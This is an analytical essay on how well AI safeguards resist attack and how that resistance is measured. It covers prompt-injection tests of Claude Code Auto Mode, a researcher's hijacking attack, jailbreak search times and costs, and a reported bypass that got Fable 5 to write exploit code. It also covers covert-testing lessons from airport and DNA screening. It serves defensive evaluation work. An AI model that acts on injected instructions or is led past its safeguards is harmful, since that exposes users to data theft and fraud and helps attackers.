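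Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode.

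If all 720 attempts against a model were independent, the rule of three would put the attacks' true success rate below about 0.4%. But the ten runs of a scenario use the same attack on the same task, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the repeats add no information, the test has only 72 independent attempts and the bound is about 4%. The right figure is somewhere between the two. The results can't narrow this range, because a tester needs some successes to measure how closely the repeats agree. Running each scenario another ten times would halve the 0.4% bound but leave the 4% bound unchanged, while adding new scenarios would lower both.

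The zero also shows very little about what Auto Mode adds. With Auto Mode off and no other safeguard in its place, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average (about twice in 2,160 attempts, if that average covers the same three models), so Auto Mode can't have removed more than that. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was worse but more informative. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's equivalent review mode on, so that layer cut the success rate by about 13 percentage points. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and didn't adapt them to the newer models or to Auto Mode.

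Other tests give a better idea of how the classifier performs alone. In one, 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests, and Auto Mode judged the same commands. Auto Mode missed 11% of them, and the testers missed 86%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that Auto Mode let through. In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The actions in both tests were already harmful, whereas a prompt injection must first get the model to attempt a harmful action. The models' own resistance therefore probably accounts for most of the zero.

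### A targeted attack on the same product

The day after Anthropic published these figures, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation. He accepted that Auto Mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but he couldn't see how any version of it would stop certain prompt injection attacks.

On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 running in Auto Mode. He ran three variants five times each, and they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four out of five. Pooling them gives 10 successes in 15 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 88%, which is very imprecise but far above 4%.

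The two results are consistent, because the 4% bound applies to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs wrote, and Rehberger built a different kind. Clean runs on the first kind, however many, could not have bounded the success rate of the second. Rehberger's percentages measure how reliably an attack works once someone has developed it, not how long a typical attacker would need to find one or how many ideas would fail along the way. He called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

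A system can also block every attack on one benchmark but not on another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode on. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3% for 129 scenarios, so the browser result would not rule out a 2.0% success rate even if both tests had used the same attacks.

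Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, Anthropic described Auto Mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". Anthropic's August announcement had already said that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. But Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying a few weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The evidence supports the claim that Auto Mode is safer than habitual clicking, but not Wu's claim.

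### Expert hours

Rehberger's success rate doesn't measure how much work the attack took. That work is often more useful to measure when a skilled attacker can always break the system eventually. With unlimited attempts, the success rate against every such system would be 100%, but one might take an afternoon to break and another a month.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compares the expert time needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. On the first, an expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 10 minutes. Finding one on the second took more than seven hours and a new, complex attack. People often cite this 40-fold difference as evidence of progress.

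It compares only two searches, though, and search times depend a lot on luck. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, the search times for two equally strong systems would still differ 40-fold or more in about 5% of such comparisons. The change in method is better evidence that safeguards improved, because a publicly known weakness no longer worked and the expert had to devise a new method.

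The improvement was also uneven. On another model, the institute's experts needed five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for a different kind of harmful request. A model with openly published weights took 20 minutes. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

Later figures are mostly for cyberattacks, so they don't extend the same series. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according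 to OpenAI's system card as cited by the security company Penligent. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. If testers find nothing in T hours, and their chance of success per hour is constant, the average time to find a bypass is probably at least T/3 hours. The 4,720 hours that Anthropic's bounty participants spent on its 2025 prototype would therefore imply an average of at least about 1,600 hours. But about 183 people did that testing, for roughly 26 hours each. Many of them presumably tried the same things, and in that time they may never get as far as one expert who spends months learning from each failure.

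An expert's search time is also a poor guide to how long later attackers will need. The institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop an attack like the one that took seven hours. But once someone publishes such an attack, a novice may need only minutes to use it.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on flagship models from four developers in June and July 2026.

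They began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Adapting them mattered because developers tend to patch the exact wording of a well-known attack. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

The 360 attacker goals cover five areas, with 72 goals in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In half of them, the attacker seeks technical details that are dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and two outside experts reviewed each of these goals. The other half are less technical but openly harmful.

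Running 1,500 attacks on 360 goals for every model would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues worked in stages. They tried each attack on eight goals per area and kept it for that area if it worked on at least four. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new goals, again with a 50% pass mark, and then tested those that passed on all 72 goals in the area. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 goals in at least one area.

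| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are the amount spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Real attackers need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests, runs about a hundred on any that look promising, and stops at the first success. The estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Neither range includes biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker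 who skipped the eight-request check would pay several times as much, up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker works, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried.

The technical paper doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the $58 attack on Grok worked in every area. A jailbreak only had to work in one area to count, and no attack of either kind was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

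### What $14,200 means

The price for the two strongest models comes from the rule of three. None of the 1,000 random attacks worked, so at most about 0.3% of all such attacks do, and an attacker would have to try at least 330 candidates on average, which Timm and colleagues convert to $14,200. The same amount appears wherever the random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. It is a lower limit set by the size of the search, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

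Even 0.3% could mean about 300,000 jailbreaks, since the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The 500 expert-built attacks also failed, which makes it less likely that so many exist, because these attacks worked far more often than random ones on the weaker models.

Grading errors make the counts too low. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and found that the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the 75% that counts as universal. People also labelled 100 random responses from each of the stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and after a second review judged none to be a successful jailbreak. That is reassuring, but a sample with no successes can't show how often the graders miss them.

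The $14,200 estimate covers what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software would pay to use the model. It leaves out the attacker's time and the chance of losing the account. A state or a well-funded group could easily afford that sum, so the estimate is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

### Known attacks as a minimum standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A model meets it if people can't reliably get operational help with these weapons or with cyberattacks by using any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques. Other developers already run defenses that stop these techniques, so a model that fails is missing protection that its developer could have added.

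Passing the standard's tests is much weaker evidence than failing them, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which cost too much to run on this scale. These are the most effective attacks against strong models, as Franco's tests of Fable 5 showed.

GPT-5.5 shows how little a pass can mean. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it using random or expert-built attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute had already developed one in six hours. Both results can be correct, because the institute's experts were free to invent an attack for that model and OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would have thought the model much harder to break than it had recently been.

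A pass also applies only to the version that FAR.AI tested. Expert-built attacks, ten of them universal, exposed a biological weakness in Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 fixed that weakness but did no better in the other four areas. FAR.AI promised updates as new models came out, and the July results can't replace those updates.

### How one bypass took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a single reported bypass led the US government to restrict a commercial model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

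Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones, and said so at launch.

Researchers at Amazon found a bypass within days. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

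Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It then tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work.

This comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have worked on harder problems that only Fable 5 could solve. "Routine defensive work" is also a generous description. When Anthropic later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should block, it put exploit development in the high-risk category and said it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A short demonstration may be much less serious than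 what that rule is meant to stop, but it is at least close to what the rule covers.

The government has said much less in public. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, an independent newsletter, also says that Amazon's discovery reportedly prompted the decision, and adds that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use. It quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress", and the government let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. Officials did not say in any of these remarks how serious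 the government thought the bypass was.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the only public source for that judgment.

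Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports the same. The classifier may add almost no protection against the outputs that Amazon reported, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It could still be worth having if the technique would also have worked on tasks that Opus 4.8 can't do, but Anthropic has published no test of that. Anthropic's 99% figure measures how well the classifier stops one known technique, not what an attacker could do after changing that technique.

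### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Four axes determine a finding's level, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

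| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
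| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level if the rubric seems to underestimate the danger, for instance when the developer has no quick fix or when one output is severe enough by itself. They can't lower it, which prevents a developer from successfully arguing for a lower level afterwards but doesn't constrain how the developer assigns the scores.

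Capability gain matters more than the other three because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone else could, it would have received a serious rating. Doing the same today would score zero because every scanner now detects the flaw.

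By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero for capability gain, which would make it CJS-0 however easy it was to use. That rating fits the harm it could have done, but it also means a safeguard can fail at a task its developer designed it for without the failure registering on the scale. A developer testing whether a layer works needs to count that failure even if nobody could have used it to do damage.

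When measured against other tools, a jailbreak of a well-protected model scores low if a rival model with weak safeguards already gives the same help with an attack. This comparison is reasonable for judging the extra risk from one jailbreak. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' failures to excuse its own, and FAR.AI's results suggest that there will usually be a weaker model to point to.

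### Developers grading their own failures

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticizes AI companies for describing their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with the one before it. Anthropic does roughly this in its June statement, which says that Fable 5's safeguards are substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Such a comparison can be true without showing that the safeguards are good enough.

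The same problem arises when a developer decides what counts as a failure. In a separate dispute, a jailbreaker known as Pliny posted what were supposedly harmful outputs from Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim, saying that some outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities.

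Anthropic may well be right about those outputs. But its definition of a jailbreak is narrower than the one in its June 30 account, which covers any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards and includes a category for minor jailbreaks. Under the narrower definition, a harmless bypass is not a jailbreak, so a company could report no jailbreaks while people regularly got past its classifiers.

Anthropic has given outsiders some ways to disagree. It published the draft scale for comment, considers outside reports through a public submission program, and has offered the government early access to test its safeguards. Its partners on the scale, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are a less convincing check because they also sell AI models and would have jailbreaks of those models scored by the same rules. Capability gain is the score that most needs an independent check, because it can reduce any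 finding to zero. Someone outside the company could check it fairly easily by giving the same tasks to weaker models and comparing the answers. They would need the tasks, though, and for the Amazon bypass only the companies and the government are known to have them.

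## Running covert tests on safeguards in use

Developers arranged or expected most of the attacks described so far, so they are good evidence of what a safeguard can do when people are paying attention to it. A covert test is a trial attack on a safeguard in use, carried out without its operators' knowledge. It measures how the safeguard performs on an ordinary day, with its actual settings, staff and maintenance.

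Safeguards can perform much worse in use than in a laboratory test. Undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, took a multi-tool with a prohibited knife blade into 30 sites run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Staff missed it at all 30, according to Government Executive (2026). Only two of the buildings had metal detectors. One was out of use. The other went off, so it would have passed a laboratory test, but the officers did nothing.

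AI safeguards can fail in the same way, as the deployment error in Anthropic's bounty program and the unannounced model change in Yang's tests showed.

Covert testers can usually make only a limited number of attempts before someone notices, and they often keep their attacks simple. Covert tests are therefore better at exposing weak safeguards than at showing that a safeguard is strong.

### Sixty-seven failures in 70 tests

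The best-known covert tests are of the US airport checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In 2015, Good Morning America reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, according to officials briefed on them. In one test, an undercover agent set off an alarm, and the officer who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

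The government has never published those figures. The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), omits even the number of tests. But in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015), Inspector General Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and told senators they were consistent across all eight airports. The testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, so getting past the checkpoint did not require expertise.

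If the reported figures are right, the failure rate was 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 88% to 99%. The interval is calculated as if the tests were independent, but tests at the same airport share staff and equipment. Accounting for this would widen the interval somewhat, but the checkpoints would still appear to miss most of what they should catch.

The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017, at 20 airports. DHS OIG (2017) found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. These results are also secret, but International Airport Review repeats an ABC News source's claim that the failure rate was around 80%.

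The lower failure rate in 2017 does not establish that screening had improved, because nobody outside government knows how many tests there were or whether they were as hard as those in 2015. If there were again 70 tests, an 80% failure rate would mean 56 failures, and chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. But the tests could still have differed in difficulty, since the 2015 round concentrated on body scanners and the officers who use them, while the 2017 round covered checkpoint equipment more generally.

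### Why the checkpoint's failure rate is not aviation security's

A covert tester arrives at the checkpoint with a weapon and a plan, having faced no risk of arrest while preparing. A real attacker has to reach the checkpoint without being caught, get through it, and then succeed on the aircraft. In *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019), an official from the inspector general's office counts 20 layers of security, one of which is passenger screening.

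Suppose that half of all bomb plots collapse before anyone reaches the airport, that the checkpoint misses 96% of the rest, and that half of the bombs that get through fail to go off. Of 100 plots, 24 would succeed, so the whole system would fail 24% of the time, not 96%. Without the checkpoint, 25 would succeed, so the checkpoint lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. The covert test therefore greatly exaggerates how often terrorists would succeed, but it still shows that the checkpoint adds very little protection. The test doesn't account for any attackers whom the checkpoint discourages from trying.

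Roth disagreed with the first half of this argument, and he had some good reasons. He said it would be misleading to imply that the tests did not accurately reflect the overall effectiveness of aviation security. His auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole and found "layers of security simply missing", so a list of 20 layers may include protection that isn't there. We also can't rely on intelligence agencies to stop attackers earlier, since they had not known of 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. Still, a test that ends at the checkpoint can't measure what would happen on the plane.

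How much the later layers help depends on the threat. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), Schneier argues that hardened cockpit doors and passengers who fight back were the most important improvements since 2001, and that much of the rest is theater. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, replies that passengers might not realize a hijacking is under way, and that future attackers could bring guns or explosives instead of knives. Schneier's case is strong for a hijacker with a knife but much weaker for a bomber, who doesn't need to reach the cockpit. A checkpoint that misses most test bombs is therefore a serious problem.

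### How covert tests lose their cover

TSA also runs its own tests, on a far larger scale. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analyzed about 12,000 of these tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. Staff based at each airport ran some of them, and visiting staff from headquarters ran the same scenarios as a check.

The airport staff recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the visitors did in all three six-month periods that GAO examined, each time by more than TSA's own rules allowed. GAO's observers saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests, as he usually did. At another, a screener said officers often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also built their own test items, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some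 items were probably easier to spot than others.

Thousands of extra tests can't correct this kind of error, because they only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. TSA had nevertheless been reporting the airport teams' detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. The two sets of testers got much closer results for checked baggage, perhaps because the officers who screen it rarely see who brought the bag.

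A separate TSA office, Inspection, had stricter methods. Its staff built all the test items centrally and hid them the same way each time. They gave testers a background story, chose airports at random, and told the local director only just before the test began. They tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because word spreads once one checkpoint notices. They also decided in advance which results to exclude, so that nobody could drop inconvenient ones later, and they reported each detection rate with a confidence interval.

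Even a well-designed covert test can leak. In April 2006, after the inspector general's auditors had tested three of 14 airports, TSA sent some 388 users of an internal email system a message that described one of the testers and explained their methods. A senior official recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had already read it, according to DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). Four recipients worked at airports that had yet to be tested. TSA replied that airport police had spread the news first and that nobody had meant to tip anyone off. But no TSA official told the auditors about the leak, and if they had known, they could have changed their methods or testers.

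Internal tests can find failures at about the same rate as outside tests. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that contract guards at US federal buildings missed prohibited items in 13 of GAO's 27 covert tests in 2024, and in about half of nearly 500 tests that the guards' own agency ran between 2020 and 2023. Running a small outside test alongside a large internal one is a fairly cheap way to check whether the internal figures can be trusted.

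### Whether the airport tests led to repairs

After the 2015 results leaked, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson quickly ordered TSA to revise its procedures, train every officer and retest its equipment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe*. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2020) found that between May 2015 and June 2019, TSA identified 62 potential risks from covert tests and reports of new threats, and changed its training in response to 56 of them.

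Other repairs took much longer. Bumgardner listed what had become of the recommendations from four rounds of covert tests.

| Date of report | What the auditors tested | Recommendations | Closed by June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Checked baggage | 5 | 4 |
| September 2015 | Body scanners | 1 | 1 |
| September 2017 | Checkpoints | 8 | 1 |
| February 2019 | Access to secure areas | 6 | 0 |

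TSA had had only four months to deal with the last six, but nearly two years for the eight from 2017. Its own process was no faster. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of the nine weaknesses Inspection had submitted for repair since 2015, and it sometimes took seven months just to decide which office should start.

Starting in June 2019, TSA had 60 days to assign each weakness an owner and a plan, and senior officials reviewed progress every quarter. In March 2020, it introduced Index Testing, a program with specially trained teams and standard test items. GAO eventually marked all nine of its 2019 recommendations as implemented.

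Closing a recommendation is real administrative progress, but it usually means that an agency has changed a procedure. Only repeating the test can show whether screeners catch more. The inspector general's office repeated its checked-baggage tests in 2014 and found no improvement since 2009, although TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training in between. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again found problems with staff, procedures and equipment. The detection rates are secret, so screening may have improved but still be inadequate.

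In July 2025, TSA began letting passengers keep their shoes on. In the most recent checkpoint audit, the inspector general's covert testers raised concerns about whether scanners could cope with the change, and the office issued its final report on November 1. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. The recommendations were still "open and unresolved", even though former secretary Kristi Noem had testified that the department had carried them all out.

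Senator Tammy Duckworth's letter in her office's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy* complicates this account. Duckworth, a Democrat who wants the policy withdrawn, writes that TSA's acting head testified to having read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with it. Perhaps the restriction covered only part of the findings. According to both accounts, TSA missed the 90-day deadline for a formal response.

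### Two audits of DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to an AI developer's. They receive mostly legitimate requests and have to pick out the few that could help someone make a weapon. Many use software to screen each requested DNA sequence and also check the customer.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) covertly placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 providers, with the FBI's knowledge. Of these, 36 shipped fragments that screening should have stopped. The test covered the whole process from order to shipment, including the software, its settings, and any employee who looked at the order, so it could not identify which part had failed. With only one order per provider, it also could not measure any single company's miss rate.

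The providers have a reasonable defense. Selling the fragments was legal, and screening in the United States was largely voluntary. They can also point out that they judge the customer as well as the sequence, and that they have good reason to trust a biosecurity organization. A stranger placing the same order might have had more trouble. The result shows that sequence screening was easy to get past, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen to a buyer with no credentials.

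A team led by Microsoft researchers tested the software alone. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran their sequences through four screening tools, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the tools' makers on a patch, after which the tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

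The two audits complement each other. Testing the software separately made it possible to find a specific fault, fix it and measure the improvement on the same sequences. But a patch doesn't help if a provider hasn't installed it or if a busy employee approves a flagged order anyway, and only a covert order would reveal either failure.

Providers also argue that the threat is very rare. James Diggans of the provider Twist Bioscience, one of Wittmann's co-authors, told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That suggests there are few attackers, though it counts only those the company noticed. Such rarity also makes screening harder for the people who do it.

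### Why people miss rare cases

People are worse at finding things they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become more inclined to answer that nothing is there.

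Even trained professionals miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted mammograms with known cancers into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% in a laboratory session where half of the cases were cancers. A hospital that relied on the laboratory figure would have underestimated its miss rate by more than half.

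The rarity of dangerous commands may partly explain why the paid testers in Anthropic's Auto Mode study missed 86% of those placed among their ordinary approval requests. Anthropic didn't vary how rare the commands were, so carelessness or ignorance could explain the misses just as well.

Airports use planted threats to test whether screeners miss rare threats and to help them miss fewer. Software projects a fictional gun or bomb onto the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and TSA uses the results to assess the operator, according to FEDweek's account of GAO's work. The operator learns immediately whether they caught it, so each image also serves as training. The planted images also make threats somewhat less rare, which gives operators more reason to keep looking.

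The last of these effects complicates the measurement. An operator who sees a planted gun every shift will probably miss fewer real guns than one who never sees any, so a short burst of planted images overstates normal performance. This matters less if the planting is permanent, because the higher detection rate is then normal. Planted images also test only the person at the screen. A tester with a real bag can discover that an officer spotted the gun but a colleague failed to find it in the search.

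### What AI developers do already

AI developers already use several parts of this method, though usually in tests that the staff involved know about. Some may do more in private.

| Part of the test | Closest public practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the test cases | Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios from Anthropic | An independent team holds the cases and chooses the dates |
| Test accounts | Bounty participants and government testers attack with the developer's knowledge | Testers use accounts that safeguard staff can't tell from customers' |
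| Planted cases | Anthropic planted dangerous commands among paid testers' requests, and Apollo Research put attacks into recorded coding sessions | Testers plant cases in the queues of working reviewers |
| Timing | Tests take place mostly before a release or after a change | Tests start at random times, including nights and holidays |
| Scoring | Developers report attack success and false refusals | Testers follow each account from its first request to a ban |

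Everything in the right-hand column is a proposal, as are the details below.

### Test accounts and planted cases

Test accounts need an ordinary history, because staff can easily recognize a new account that sends nothing but weapons questions as a test. Testers should use each account for normal work first, vary the payment details and writing style between accounts, and retire an account once staff have identified it. They should also run harmless accounts that look suspicious, such as one for a toxicology student, so that a team can't get a perfect score by banning everyone.

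The attacks should range from plain requests to public jailbreaks. GAO criticized TSA for choosing its covert tests by professional judgment alone, so testers should start from the developer's list of the most serious threats and record why they picked each case.

Planted cases go directly into the review queue as complete conversations, so they test the reviewer without a test account having to get past every earlier layer. How rare they should be depends on how common harmful conversations are in the queue, not in the service as a whole. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 90 of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers then receive 1,089 conversations, about 8% of them harmful. Adding 22 planted harmful cases would raise this to about 10%, a change few reviewers would notice.

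Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. This is fairer to them, and airport screening suggests that it needn't spoil the test. The prevalence effect mainly concerns the human stages, because an AI reviewer with a fixed threshold applies the same standard however rare the bad cases are. But people set that threshold, and they may raise it if there are too many false alarms.

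### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on the miss rate the developer expects, p, and on the acceptable margin of error, d:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

A developer needs about 384 planted cases to measure a miss rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, but only about 138 to measure it to within 5. In the queue above, planting 384 cases would take between 17 and 18 batches of 1,089 conversations. If only one flagged conversation in 1,000 were harmful, adding even one planted case per 1,000 would double the rate of harmful conversations, and the test would take 384,000 reviews. The developer would then have to accept a wider margin, a longer test or a less realistic one.

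Cases that resemble each other add less information. If each test account or scenario supplies m cases, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same account or scenario, the developer should multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten cases per account and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and the required sample rises from 384 cases to about 1,075. Using more accounts with fewer cases each is usually better.

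To measure what one layer adds, testers need two groups. They could randomly assign test accounts to have the layer on or off, while real customers keep their full protection. They would need about 430 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attack success from 10% to 5%. A first round can be much smaller, because 30 attempts are enough to reveal a safeguard that misses nearly everything, as the airport checkpoints did.

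### Following a request all the way to a ban

Log review and account bans work only if several steps succeed in turn, so testing each step separately can make the whole process look stronger than it is. Suppose 100 test accounts send harmful requests for a week and 40 get a harmful answer.

| What happens to the 40 accounts | Accounts left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring flags the account | 30 | 75% |
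| A reviewer opens the case | 24 | 80% |
| The reviewer recognizes misuse | 18 | 75% |
| The developer bans the account | 15 | 83% |

Each step works at least three-quarters of the time, but the developer bans only 15 of the 40 accounts, or 38%. Hiring more reviewers or simplifying the ban procedure might bring the biggest improvement, and testing the classifier alone would not have shown this.

The testers should also record how long each ban took, how many harmful answers the account received beforehand, and whether the same person could open another account. For each miss, they should note the cause, such as a layer that was switched off, a setting that was out of date, a case that nobody opened, or a reviewer who made the wrong decision. TSA's testers had trouble assigning causes consistently, so the categories need clear definitions before the test begins.

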